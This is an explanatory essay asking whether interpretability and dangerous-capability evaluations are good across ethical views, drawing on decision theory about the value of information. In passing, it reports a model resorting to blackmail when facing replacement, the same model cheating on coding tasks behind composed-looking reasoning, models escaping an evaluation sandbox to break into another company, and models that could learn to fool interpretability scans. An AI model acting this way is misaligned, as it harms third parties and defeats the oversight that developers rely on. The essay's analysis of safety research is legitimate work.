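# Whether interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations are good under almost any values

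## What the two kinds of research are, and what it means to be good under almost any values

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal computations, not only its outputs. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as aiding a cyberattack or acting autonomously against its operators. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups do both. People who work on AI safety often recommend both as work that donors and researchers can support even if they disagree about ethics, on the grounds that better knowledge helps people pursue whatever goals they have.

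### Looking inside a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, is a neural network, which is a long series of calculations whose settings are learned from text. Developers choose the training process but not the methods the network ends up using, and in almost all cases they do not understand those methods, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network turns input text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer until it produces the next word. Researchers with access to the model can record all of these numbers, but nobody has labelled them with what they represent.

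The methods a network learns can be odd. Researchers once trained a small network to add on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total was more than 12. The network learned to use a Fourier transform, combining waves of different frequencies, and people worked this out only afterwards.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field into two approaches. In one, reverse engineering, researchers start from the network, break its activity into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work looks instead for features, each a pattern across many neurons that stands for one thing. A common tool for finding features, sparse dictionary learning, rewrites the network's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list. Researchers can then trace circuits,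 the groups of components that carry out a computation together, by altering one component and watching what changes later in the network.

The other approach starts from a human concept and looks for it in the network. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect, say, whether a statement is false. Because a probe finds correlations, it may detect information that the network carries but doesn't use. Researchers can check this by steering, which means adding a pattern to the activations while the model runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

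A 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, goes through these steps in order. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, took 171 words for emotions. For each they had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories, twelve on each of a hundred topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activations. For "desperate", the calculation was in essence:

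vector for "desperate" = average activation on "desperate" stories − average activation across all emotions

The researchers also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. The vectors might still reflect only vocabulary, so they tested them on prompts in which only a number changed. When a user reported taking larger doses of Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active.

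In one steering test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, reports that an early, unreleased version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The vectors had the same effects on how often the model cheated on programming tasks that have no honest solution. In some of those runs the model cheated more while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a person who read only the text would have had no warning. This is probably the work's best argument for looking inside a model at all. As the researchers stress, none of these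 results shows that the model feels anything.

Anthropic gives much the same reason for its whole interpretability programme, which is meant to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a gap between a model's stated reasoning and what it is doing. Sharkey and colleagues list broader goals, including monitoring models for signs of dangerous behaviour, editing their internal mechanisms, and predicting what they will do in new situations. The field is still far from achieving most of these. Their list also includes improving how models train and run, which is a goal for anyone trying to build stronger models.

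### Testing what a model can do

Ordinary tests of AI models cover bias, toxicity and truthfulness, among other things. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed adding tests for much larger harms, for example tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which test what it is inclined to do. The capabilities they listed include cyber-offence, help with weapons, deception, long-term planning and the ability to escape onto other computers and keep running there. They use a deliberately pessimistic rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own goals go wrong.

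An evaluator picks a task that stands in for the harm, because nobody can test the harm itself. Evaluators then try to draw out the most that the model can do, a step called elicitation. They give it tools, time and computing power, and they often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. If a model fails because it refused or had no way to run code, the result shows little about what a determined attacker could get out of it. Finally, someone compares the result with a threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said in advance that it will take stronger precautions.

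The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a current example on 1 December 2026. Its Zero Energy test is a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising break-ins, and its builders did not deliberately include a way to break in. The model starts with access to the network but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models did so in every run they completed, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts, and a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

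The result understates what the models can do, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could all improve on it, and the institute treats it as a minimum. It also overstates the danger to a well-defended firm. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the reasons: no security team was watching, some standard Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended.

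When OpenAI came to believe that GPT-6 Astra, the first of these models, had crossed a danger threshold, it required stronger safeguards but still released the model. The threshold was the Critical level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule this level out after internal tests. By 1 September the company believed that the model had reached it, and *Path to Astra* (2026) accepted that stronger safeguards were needed both during development and before release. OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports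 that it had by then significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

A model can also score high on a task without bringing anyone much closer to causing harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes this its main theme. It recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome, and which obstacles remain. It cites two biology studies. In one, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work.

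### Four families of values

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and its members often debate ethics and AI. In June 2022, Jack Malde commented on abrahamrowe's (2022) post *Critiques of EA that I want to read* on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site. Malde had heard that the best approach to AI safety may depend on one's ethical views, but had never seen a clear explanation of how or why. To Malde, the problem seemed to be aligning AI with human interests, which should be good under almost any ethical view. The only exception Malde could think of was that human interests might leave out animals or artificial minds. MichaelStJules replied with a reading list, mostly research agendas from two organisations that work on preventing suffering.

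Most of the disagreement that matters here lies between four families of values.

On the impersonal view, the welfare of everyone who may ever exist matters, including people whose existence depends on our choices. Since the future could hold far more people than the present, someone who holds this view cares most that AI development avoids extinction or any other permanent loss of a good future, and will usually accept some delay to prevent such a loss.

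On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter according to how they affect particular people. The simplest version counts only people who already exist. Someone who holds this view wants AI not to kill or injure people now alive, and may also want its medical benefits to arrive in time to help them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled the trade-off between these two goals.

The suffering-focused view gives priority to preventing suffering, above all extreme suffering on a large scale. Its adherents want AI development to avoid futures with vast numbers of suffering minds, perhaps digital ones. They think such futures could come about even if humanity survives.

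Ordinary concern about near-term harms is more a priority than a theory. People who have it want AI not to defraud, discriminate against or endanger anyone over the next few years, and want someone held accountable when it does.

Theories within each family differ. On some person-affecting theories, which are called asymmetric, creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. MichaelStJules thought that on such theories human extinction could plausibly be good, fairly unimportant, or very bad, and that the focus of AI safety work would probably shift a good deal.

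### Three claims that sound alike

The sign of a piece of work is whether doing it is better or worse overall than not doing it, by a given set of values, regardless of how large the difference is. The sign depends on facts as well as values, so two people with the same values can disagree about a project's sign because one expects it to speed up AI by a year and the other by a day.

Calling a project good under almost any values can mean that it is net positive under each of the main ethical views. This is the strict claim, and it is what "good across ethical views" properly means. A looser claim is that the project is net positive on an average of those views, weighted by how plausible one finds each. The phrase can also mean only that the project is acceptable to everyone, in that nobody expects it to do serious damage by their own values.

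The three can easily give different results. The numbers in this table are invented, and a positive number means the project makes things better by that view.

| View (weight) | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal (0.4) | +10 | +2 | +4 |
| Person-affecting (0.2) | +2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Suffering-focused (0.2) | −6 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Near-term harms (0.2) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Weighted average | +3.4 | +1.4 | +1.6 |

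Project A has the best average but fails the strict test because it is bad on the suffering-focused view. A donor who goes by the average would choose it, but a coalition of all four camps would split over it. Project B has the lowest average but is the only project with a positive score on every view. Project C is slightly bad on two of the four views, but it is acceptable to everyone if people tolerate losses smaller than 1.

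Averages also need a common scale, which ethical theories do not come with. In the same discussion, MichaelStJules gave the example of one theory that counts pleasure and suffering alike and another that counts suffering many times as much as pleasure. One can put them on a common scale by giving suffering the same value in both, which lowers the value of pleasure in the second, or by giving pleasure the same value in both, which raises the value of suffering in the second. Neither theory settles which is right. Malde had suggested using rough labels such as "very bad" and "astronomically bad", but MichaelStJules answered that such labels are too vague to fix the scale. The choice of scale can decide the outcome, since multiplying the suffering-focused row by four lowers project A's average from +3.4 to −0.2.

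The strict test does not have this problem, since multiplying a row by a positive number never changes its signs. But it gives every view a veto, and somebody who wants humanity to die out will object to safety work that succeeds. That is presumably why people say "almost any" values.

### How the work could do harm

The usual reason to expect this research to be good under every set of values is the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves when people learn something before deciding. But the knowledge, or the work of getting it, could also make things worse in several ways. Not everyone would count all of these as harms, and someone who wants the benefits of AI soon may welcome the first two.

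- Interpretability findings may help developers build more capable models, a form of capability spillover, which is progress in what AI can do that results from work meant to make it safer.
- Capability tests may have the same effect by giving developers targets to train towards.
- Precise control over models may let their owners bring about value lock-in, a state in which one set of values governs the future and can no longer be changed.
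- Published test scores may push companies or governments to race harder.
- Test results and methods may be an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information, if they show people how to misuse a model.
- A test may itself cause an accident, as in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped the environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and, as CSIS describes, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.
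- Either kind of work may reassure people falsely, or lend itself to safety-washing, which means presenting ordinary capability progress or inconclusive tests as evidence of safety.

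## The case that better knowledge of AI helps whatever one values

People who learn something before making a decision can still do what they would have done anyway, so it is hard to see how free knowledge could leave them worse off. The mathematician I. J. Good turned this idea into a theorem in his 1967 note *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. This theorem is probably the best reason to expect interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations to help people whatever their values.

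I. J. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, as Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A bettor could work out a horse's chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, or from that fact and many others about the race. Under the theory of probability Ayer was attacking, both figures are correct relative to their evidence, so it is unclear why anyone should prefer to bet on the second. Good answered that someone who looks at the extra evidence first can expect to do at least as well as someone who doesn't. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had already published a version of this result in 1931, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had left another in an unpublished note.

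### Good's theorem

Suppose someone has to choose between several acts, doesn't know which of several hypotheses is true, and can first run a free test. Let P(H) be the probability of hypothesis H, and P(E | H) the probability that the test gives result E if H is true. Let u(A, H) be the utility of act A if H is true, meaning how good the outcome would be by that person's own values. Then define:

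v(A, E) = sum over all H of P(H) × P(E | H) × u(A, H)

This is the part of act A's expected utility that comes from cases where the test gives result E. Adding these parts over all the results gives A's total expected utility.

Without the test, the person has to pick one act for all cases. With it, they can pick the best act for each result:

value without the test = max over A of [sum over E of v(A, E)]

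value with the test = sum over E of [max over A of v(A, E)]

The second value can't be smaller than the first. If A\* is the best single act, then for each result E the best available act is at least as good as A\*, because A\* is still available. Adding up over the results gives the theorem. The test has positive value if it has some chance of giving a result after which A\* would no longer be the best choice.

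Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, reaches the same conclusion by imagining that the result has already come in. Whatever the result, the person will think their new choice at least as good as the one they would have made without it. If they can foresee that they will be glad of the information either way, they should want it now.

Good's proof rests on assumptions that Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The test must be free, and it must not change the facts or the available acts. Skyrms gives the example of lighting a match to check that it is dry, which uses up the match. The person must also expect to revise their beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability and then choose the act that looks best, so the proof doesn't cover someone who expects to explain away a bad result. Good worked within the standard theory of rational choice,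 and the theorem fails in some rival theories.

### Deciding whether to release a model

In an example with invented numbers, a developer's new model has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous. Releasing the model is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and holding it back is worth 0. Releasing it without a test is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, so the developer holds it back and gets 0.

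Now add a free test that is right 90% of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous. There are four possible outcomes, with these probabilities:

| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Fails the test | 0.08 | 0.18 |

If the model fails, the developer still holds back, because releasing it would be worth 0.08 × 10 − 0.18 × 100 = −17.2. If it passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to under 3% (0.02 out of 0.74), and the developer releases it. Releasing on a pass is worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.2. The developer would get 0 without the test, so the value of information is 5.2. A perfect test would be worth 8.

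A test that was right only 70% of the time would be worth nothing here, because release would still have a slightly negative expected value after a pass, and the developer would hold back whatever the result.

The gain is also only an average. Two times in a hundred, the developer releases a dangerous model that it would have held back without the test, and loses 100. Pettigrew points out that true evidence can mislead. The theorem holds because, weighted by probability, the cases in which evidence helps outweigh those in which it hurts.

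### Why the theorem seems to cover every ethical view

The proof holds whatever the utilities measure, so they can come from the impersonal view, the suffering-focused view or any other. If someone can use their view to score outcomes with numbers, and they make the decision themselves, they never expect to lose from a free test. The proof also doesn't need a common scale for different views, because it only compares scores within the same view.

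Suppose three developers face the same release decision with the same 90% test and differ only in how bad they think releasing a dangerous model would be.

| Cost of releasing a dangerous model | Without the test | With the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Release: 4 | Release on a pass: 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | Hold back: 0 | Release on a pass: 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | Hold back: 0 | Hold back anyway: 0 | 0 |

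The developer in the last row might hold the impersonal view and fear losing the whole future. A test that is right 90% of the time would not change that developer's decision, but one that is right more than about 96% of the time would. This is a reason to want better tests. Hosiasson proved that replacing one free source of evidence with a more informative one never lowers expected value, a result that Pettigrew notes is more general than Good's theorem.

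No view loses from the test, so it is acceptable to everyone. But as the zero in that row shows, the test has positive value only for people whose decision it might change, so the theorem alone can't support the strict claim.

All of this assumes that each of the three makes their own decision. In practice, a few companies decide which advanced models to release, and none of the three can be sure what another will do with the same result. Research can also do harm if it makes AI more capable or helps people misuse it. Applying Good's theorem to AI therefore requires arguing that such harms are small and that the people who learn something will use it well.

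### Knowing what models can do

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped start ARC Evals (now METR), which tests models for dangerous capabilities. The group asked him to explain publicly why it should share more of its findings. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that sharing test tasks, results and descriptions of what models do well or badly would significantly reduce the risks from powerful AI, even if it also attracted investment.

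One reason was that developers who underestimate a model won't take enough precautions. How much security a company needs, for example, depends on how much harm a stolen model could do. Governments also respond to dangerous capabilities, and Christiano expected information about these to affect policy more than investment. Even careful developers can fail if they wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use, or can't get around their controls. Clearer facts also make reckless policies harder to defend. Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent, which would far outweigh the harm from faster progress.

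AISI's wrong prediction about Zero Energy is the kind of underestimate that worried Christiano, and the institute found the mistake by running the test.

Christiano called the importance of this information "pretty robust across worldviews", partly because it followed from his own picture of how AI could go wrong. Scientists also generally presume that more accurate information reduces risk unless there is a strong argument against it. Even people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose background views differ greatly from Christiano's, tell stories of disaster in which people wildly underestimate what AI can do. But Christiano thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, would probably still oppose sharing the information.

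But people with these worldviews differ mainly in their beliefs about AI, and much less in their values. Christiano's post is mostly about the risk of AI systems taking over, which presumably all of them want to prevent. It gives good reasons to think capability information is useful whether one expects AI to be easy or hard to control. It doesn't show that the information is good for someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, or who mainly wants new medicines soon.

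Christiano anticipated the suspicion that it is too convenient for so many considerations to point the same way. Christiano replied that the case for the evaluation project already looked this lopsided beforehand, which was the reason for backing it, and that there had been no search for arguments afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of Christiano's motives, but it adds no evidence. Christiano also denied that secrecy was a safe default, arguing that keeping the public uninformed could itself end in catastrophe. In April 2024, Christiano was announced as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body concerned with testing advanced models.

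### Seeing inside them

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that many of the risks of AI arise because nobody can see why a model does what it does.

The benefits on Amodei's list are varied enough that each of the four families of values can find something in it:

- Researchers could look directly for deception and power-seeking, which matter most to people who fear losing the whole future. Asking a model about them is unreliable, and Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists.
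- Developers might be able to block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Lenders could use AI in mortgage decisions, which the law requires them to explain.
- Biologists could learn more from models that predict DNA and protein data, which might eventually help patients alive today.
- Philosophers would have better evidence about whether AI systems can suffer.

Amodei's long-run aim is a kind of brain scan for models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. It would also show what a model is good and bad at. Developers would scan a model, try to fix any problems through training, and scan it again. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei was willing to bet strongly that a sophisticated and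 reliable version of the scan would exist within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both guesses were right, the models most important to scan would arrive years before the scan was ready.

The evidence at the time was encouraging but limited. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers had therefore found perhaps 3% of them at most. In one exercise, a team deliberately put a flaw into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

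The essay's best argument may be in a footnote. Training can reward a model for appearing well behaved, so a check that plays no part in training is especially valuable. Amodei therefore warns against training models directly on interpretability results, which would then stop being independent evidence. In the release example, the developer could add a second test that is also right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Releasing only if the model passes both is worth 0.648 × 10 − 0.002 × 100 = 6.28, compared with 5.2 for one test. A second test that made exactly the same mistakes as the first would add nothing.

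By September 2026 Amodei wanted companies to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Interpretability and testing are among the things he thinks would benefit from the time, according to the Indian Express (*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also admits in the essay that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models (quoted in Spanish in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció*, 2026). That makes Anthropic's 2027 goal look ambitious, though not impossible, since a scan could catch most problems without explaining most of the model.

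In 2025 Amodei thought a slowdown was barely possible even with compelling evidence of danger, and expected that evidence to come most likely from interpretability. Amodei was eventually persuaded by how fast AI had begun to improve with the help of AI, and by the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. People could observe both without looking inside a model. So the argument for interpretability still depends a good deal on what it may be able to do later.

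The case also depends on who gets the results. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, objects that interpretability and the other work on Amodei's list produce knowledge that stays inside the company. Amodei's plan partly addresses this by having outside evaluators work at Anthropic with access much like an employee's. Infobae reports that they could publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control, although Anthropic could remove sensitive information.

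Even then, someone has to act on what they find. Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that controlling a model depends both on how well people can see inside it and on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Good's theorem assumes the equivalent of that second condition.

### Keeping options open

Many people aren't sure which values are right. If they may learn more about ethics later, they have a reason to avoid choices they can't undo. Suppose someone could deploy AI irreversibly. Deployment is worth 10 on one ethical view and −8 on another, and the person thinks the two views are equally likely. Deploying now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. Waiting to find out which view is right, and deploying only if it is the first, has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. So the person should wait if waiting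 reduces the expected value by less than 4.

Research on AI can help protect the chance to find out which view is right, though it won't settle the question. Testing a model's capabilities before release may show that it could do irreversible damage. Interpretability might help developers find goals nobody intended in a model while they can still retrain it. Findings of either kind could also give a government grounds to delay a release. Amodei adds in his September essay that more time would let the public deliberate about how to use AI.

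AI policy has already followed this pattern to some extent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalls that Anthropic and other safety advocates had pushed for measures such as transparency laws because these kept options open and gave a better view of what was coming. Stricter rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers. Once he thought the dangers were clear, above all in cybersecurity, Amodei called for compulsory outside tests of the most powerful models. These would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei also worried that the action governments were starting to take was at least a year behind the technology. Options can be lost while people gather information.

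This argument is less secure than Good's theorem. The sum above puts two ethical views on a common scale, and there may be no right way to do that. Some people also can't say even roughly how likely each view is to be right. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, such as these, under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. Waiting is also worth less to someone already confident about their values, and a person who needs a new treatment soon may lose a great deal by waiting.

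## When better knowledge makes outcomes worse

Good's theorem covers one person who learns something for free and then decides alone. Few people with a stake in AI are in that position. A company usually decides whether to release a model, its rivals react to what they hear, and everyone else lives with the result. The proof also assumes that the person has exact probabilities and a complete list of what might happen, which nobody has for the long-term future.

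### When someone else decides

In the release example, a cautious developer with no test would hold its model back. With a free test that is right 90% of the time, the developer gains 5.2 on average. An outsider who has no say in the decision would, like the developer, lose 100 from a dangerous release, but would also lose 5 from a safe one. The outsider might be an illustrator whose work the model would replace, or someone who thinks that more capable AI makes a future full of suffering more likely.

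Without the test the developer releases nothing, and the outsider gets 0. With it the developer releases the model whenever it passes, and the outsider gets:

0.72 × (−5) + 0.02 × (−100) = −5.6

Even an outsider who gains 2 from a safe release would lose on average, since 0.72 × 2 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.56. They suffer the full harm of a mistake but get only a small share of the benefit.

The best reply is that the outsider's loss depends on what the developer would have done without the test. Here is how the original outsider fares with the three developers from the earlier comparison, who differ only in how bad they think releasing a dangerous model would be.

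| Developer's own cost of a dangerous release | Outsider without the test | Outsider with the test | Change for the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −24 | −5.6 | +18.4 |
| 100 | 0 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer in the top row would have released the model untested, so the outsider gains a great deal from the test. People therefore have good reason to want testing if they expect developers to be careless, but may not if they expect them to be cautious. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after it accepted that the model had crossed its Critical threshold, which suggests that the testing mostly affected the safeguards and that the company was always likely to release the model in some form.

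A more accurate test also helps, but even with a perfect test the outsider still loses 4. If these scores were sums of money, the developer's gain of 8 from a perfect test would be enough to compensate the outsider, though the outsider would still lose unless the developer actually paid. The developer's gain of 5.2 from the 90% test would not be enough.

### When other people react

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) that true, free, public information can leave everyone worse off. Insurance is the standard example.

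Suppose two farmers have 100 each, and a flood is going to wipe out one of them. Either is equally likely to be the victim. Both dislike risk, which economists often represent by taking the square root of a person's money as its value to them. If the farmers agree beforehand to share whatever is left, each is certain to have 50, which is worth √50, or about 7.1. But if a forecaster announces which farm will flood before they sign, the lucky farmer will refuse to share. Looking ahead to such an announcement, each farmer expects:

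0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5

Both would pay to keep the forecaster quiet, because the forecast makes it impossible to insure against the flood and does nothing to reduce the damage.

The farmers can avoid the problem by signing before the forecast. The forecast may also be worth having if they can use it to reduce the flood's damage. If the unlucky farmer could use the warning to save more than about 17 of the 100, both farmers would expect to gain from it even without insurance. Hirshleifer also accepted that information can benefit society when people use it to change what they produce.

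AI tests could make outcomes better or worse. Companies that don't know which of them is ahead may all be willing to accept common limits, but if a published test result reveals the leader, that company may no longer want them. This happens in some models of an AI race. A test can also reduce harm if it leads a developer to fix a dangerous flaw.

Information can even hurt the person who gets it. Suppose a painting is equally likely to be genuine or fake. If genuine, it is worth 100 to its owner and 120 to a collector, and if fake, it is worth nothing to either. While neither knows which it is, the owner values it at 50 and the collector at 60, so they can trade at 55 and each gain 5.

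Now suppose the owner finds out whether the painting is genuine, and the collector knows that the owner has found out. An owner with a genuine painting won't sell for less than 100. At any lower price, the collector would be certain to get a fake, and at 100 or more, the collector would be paying too much for a painting that is still only worth 60 on average. So they don't trade, and the owner loses the gain of 5. If the owner had found out secretly, they could have profited greatly by keeping a genuine painting or selling a fake for 55.

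Good's theorem can fail in games, where each player's best move depends on what the others do. The theorem assumes that the rest of the world stays fixed, but other players change their behaviour when they learn that someone knows more. Two-player games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss are an exception, because extra information never hurts the player who gets it. But any benefit to that player comes at the opponent's expense.

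### When beliefs are imprecise

A researcher estimating how likely a model is to be dangerous may only be able to give a range. Philosophers represent such a belief as a set of probabilities that all fit the evidence. *Can free evidence be bad?* by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele describes a case in which free evidence turns an exact probability into a wide range.

Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how many of each color are in each urn. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn and then draw a marble from it at random. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. All twenty marbles are equally likely to be drawn, so the probability of black is exactly one half, and the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

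Before betting, the bettor can find out for free which urn the coin chose. Either urn might contain no black marbles or ten, so after finding out, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 1 and the bet's expected value from −1 to 3. A cautious bettor who judges each option by its lowest expected value will turn the bet down and get 0. A bettor who foresees this would pay up to 1 to avoid finding out.

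Interpretability could produce evidence like this. Suppose researchers know that half of all models of some type are dangerous and that half contain a certain internal pattern, but have no idea whether the pattern goes with danger or with safety. The probability that a given model is dangerous is one half before they look inside it, but could be anything from zero to one afterward, whether or not they find the pattern.

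The standard way of updating imprecise beliefs revises every probability in the set, so it doesn't let them ignore a finding they can't interpret, even though it seems they should. Bradley and Steele keep this way of updating but reject the cautious bettor's decision rule in favor of a more permissive one, maximality, which rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the set.

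They picture the set as a committee, with one member for each probability. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in urn Y. Each thinks that learning the urn would be worth 1.5 if they could place the bet themselves. But the committee places it, and neither member knows what the committee will do. Mrs Black thinks learning could be worth 1.5, 1, 0 or −0.5, depending on when the committee bets. Paying a small fee to stay ignorant is worth slightly less than 1. Neither option is clearly better, so the rule permits both. Like the outsider in the release example, Mrs Black can't count on benefiting from the knowledge because she doesn't control how others will use it.

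Bradley and Steele prove that this rule always permits looking at free evidence. It may also permit refusing the evidence, or even paying to avoid it, but it never requires either. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better. People with such beliefs may therefore welcome research on AI, but they can't use Good's theorem to show that doing the research is better than not doing it.

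### When looking changes things, or shows them inexactly

The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes several situations that change when someone looks at information about them. In the simplest, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and could spoil the novel by reading a plot summary first. In another, a psychologist puts $1 into whichever of two boxes she expects a person with no information to choose. Without any information, the person can expect to get the dollar. A friend then offers a note that says which box holds the dollar and is 90% likely to be right. Someone who reads the note will follow it and get 90 cents on average.

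AI research can also change the models it studies. If developers train a model against an interpretability scan, which Amodei warned against, the model may learn to pass the scan while keeping the fault the scan was meant to detect.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, question two other assumptions, one of which is that people know exactly what they have learned. They imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand, which points to one of sixty positions numbered from 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it points at 53, they can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of these are even. If it points at an even number, two of the three possibilities are odd. So a glance always makes the wrong answer to whether the number is odd or even seem more likely. If a bet on either answer costs 60 cents and pays $1, a person who looks first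 will buy the losing bet, while a person who doesn't look will sensibly buy neither.

This case depends on two assumptions that could easily fail. The person must be unable to tell exactly which three positions the glance left open, since otherwise they would know that the middle one was right. They must also put more than 25% on each of the two neighbouring positions, and many people would probably put most of their confidence in the middle one. Ahmed and Salow only need the case to be possible, since they are attacking the idea that looking first is obviously right.

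Ahmed and Salow also question the standard theory's account of risk. In a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 100, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a ticket that pays $5 million on ten numbers, $1 million on another eighty-nine and nothing on the last. But many of the same people prefer a ticket that pays $5 million on ten numbers to one that pays $1 million on eleven. Suppose they can first learn whether the draw is among the eleven numbers on which their choice matters. If it is, both decisions become a choice between $1 million for certain and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. They will then presumably choose the same way in both, which means going against their original preference in one, and in that decision they would rather not know. Standard decision theory treats these preferences as irrational, but Ahmed and Salow point out that some other serious theories allow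 them.

They replace Good's theorem with a principle that avoids both problems: people should take any free chance to make their action depend on the true answer to a question, in whatever way looks best to them beforehand. People can't expect to lose by this, because one option is to act the same whatever the answer is. A developer that fixes its release thresholds before running a test, and keeps to them, comes close to following this principle. Doing so protects the developer from its own later reactions, but not an outsider who would have chosen different thresholds.

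### When people can't foresee most of the consequences

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) makes an argument that, if correct, applies to almost any attempt to improve the long-term future. An impartial altruist cares about an action's effects on everyone, everywhere and at all times. People have never thought of most of the ways such effects could come about, and they have only a vague idea of the rest. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers an enormous variety of futures. The possibilities people notice are also not a fair sample, because they depend on what those people find interesting, what they read and whom they talk to.

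DiGiovanni replaces the usual single expected value with a set of values, calculated in four steps:

1. List the possibilities one has thought of, and add a catch-all for everything else.
2. Divide each possibility into more specific versions. A misaligned AI might use everything within reach to make paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of it.
3. Give each version a value, and use every set of weights that seems reasonable. The paperclip version might get a weight of 0.8 or only 0.2.
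4. Calculate the expected value with each set of weights.

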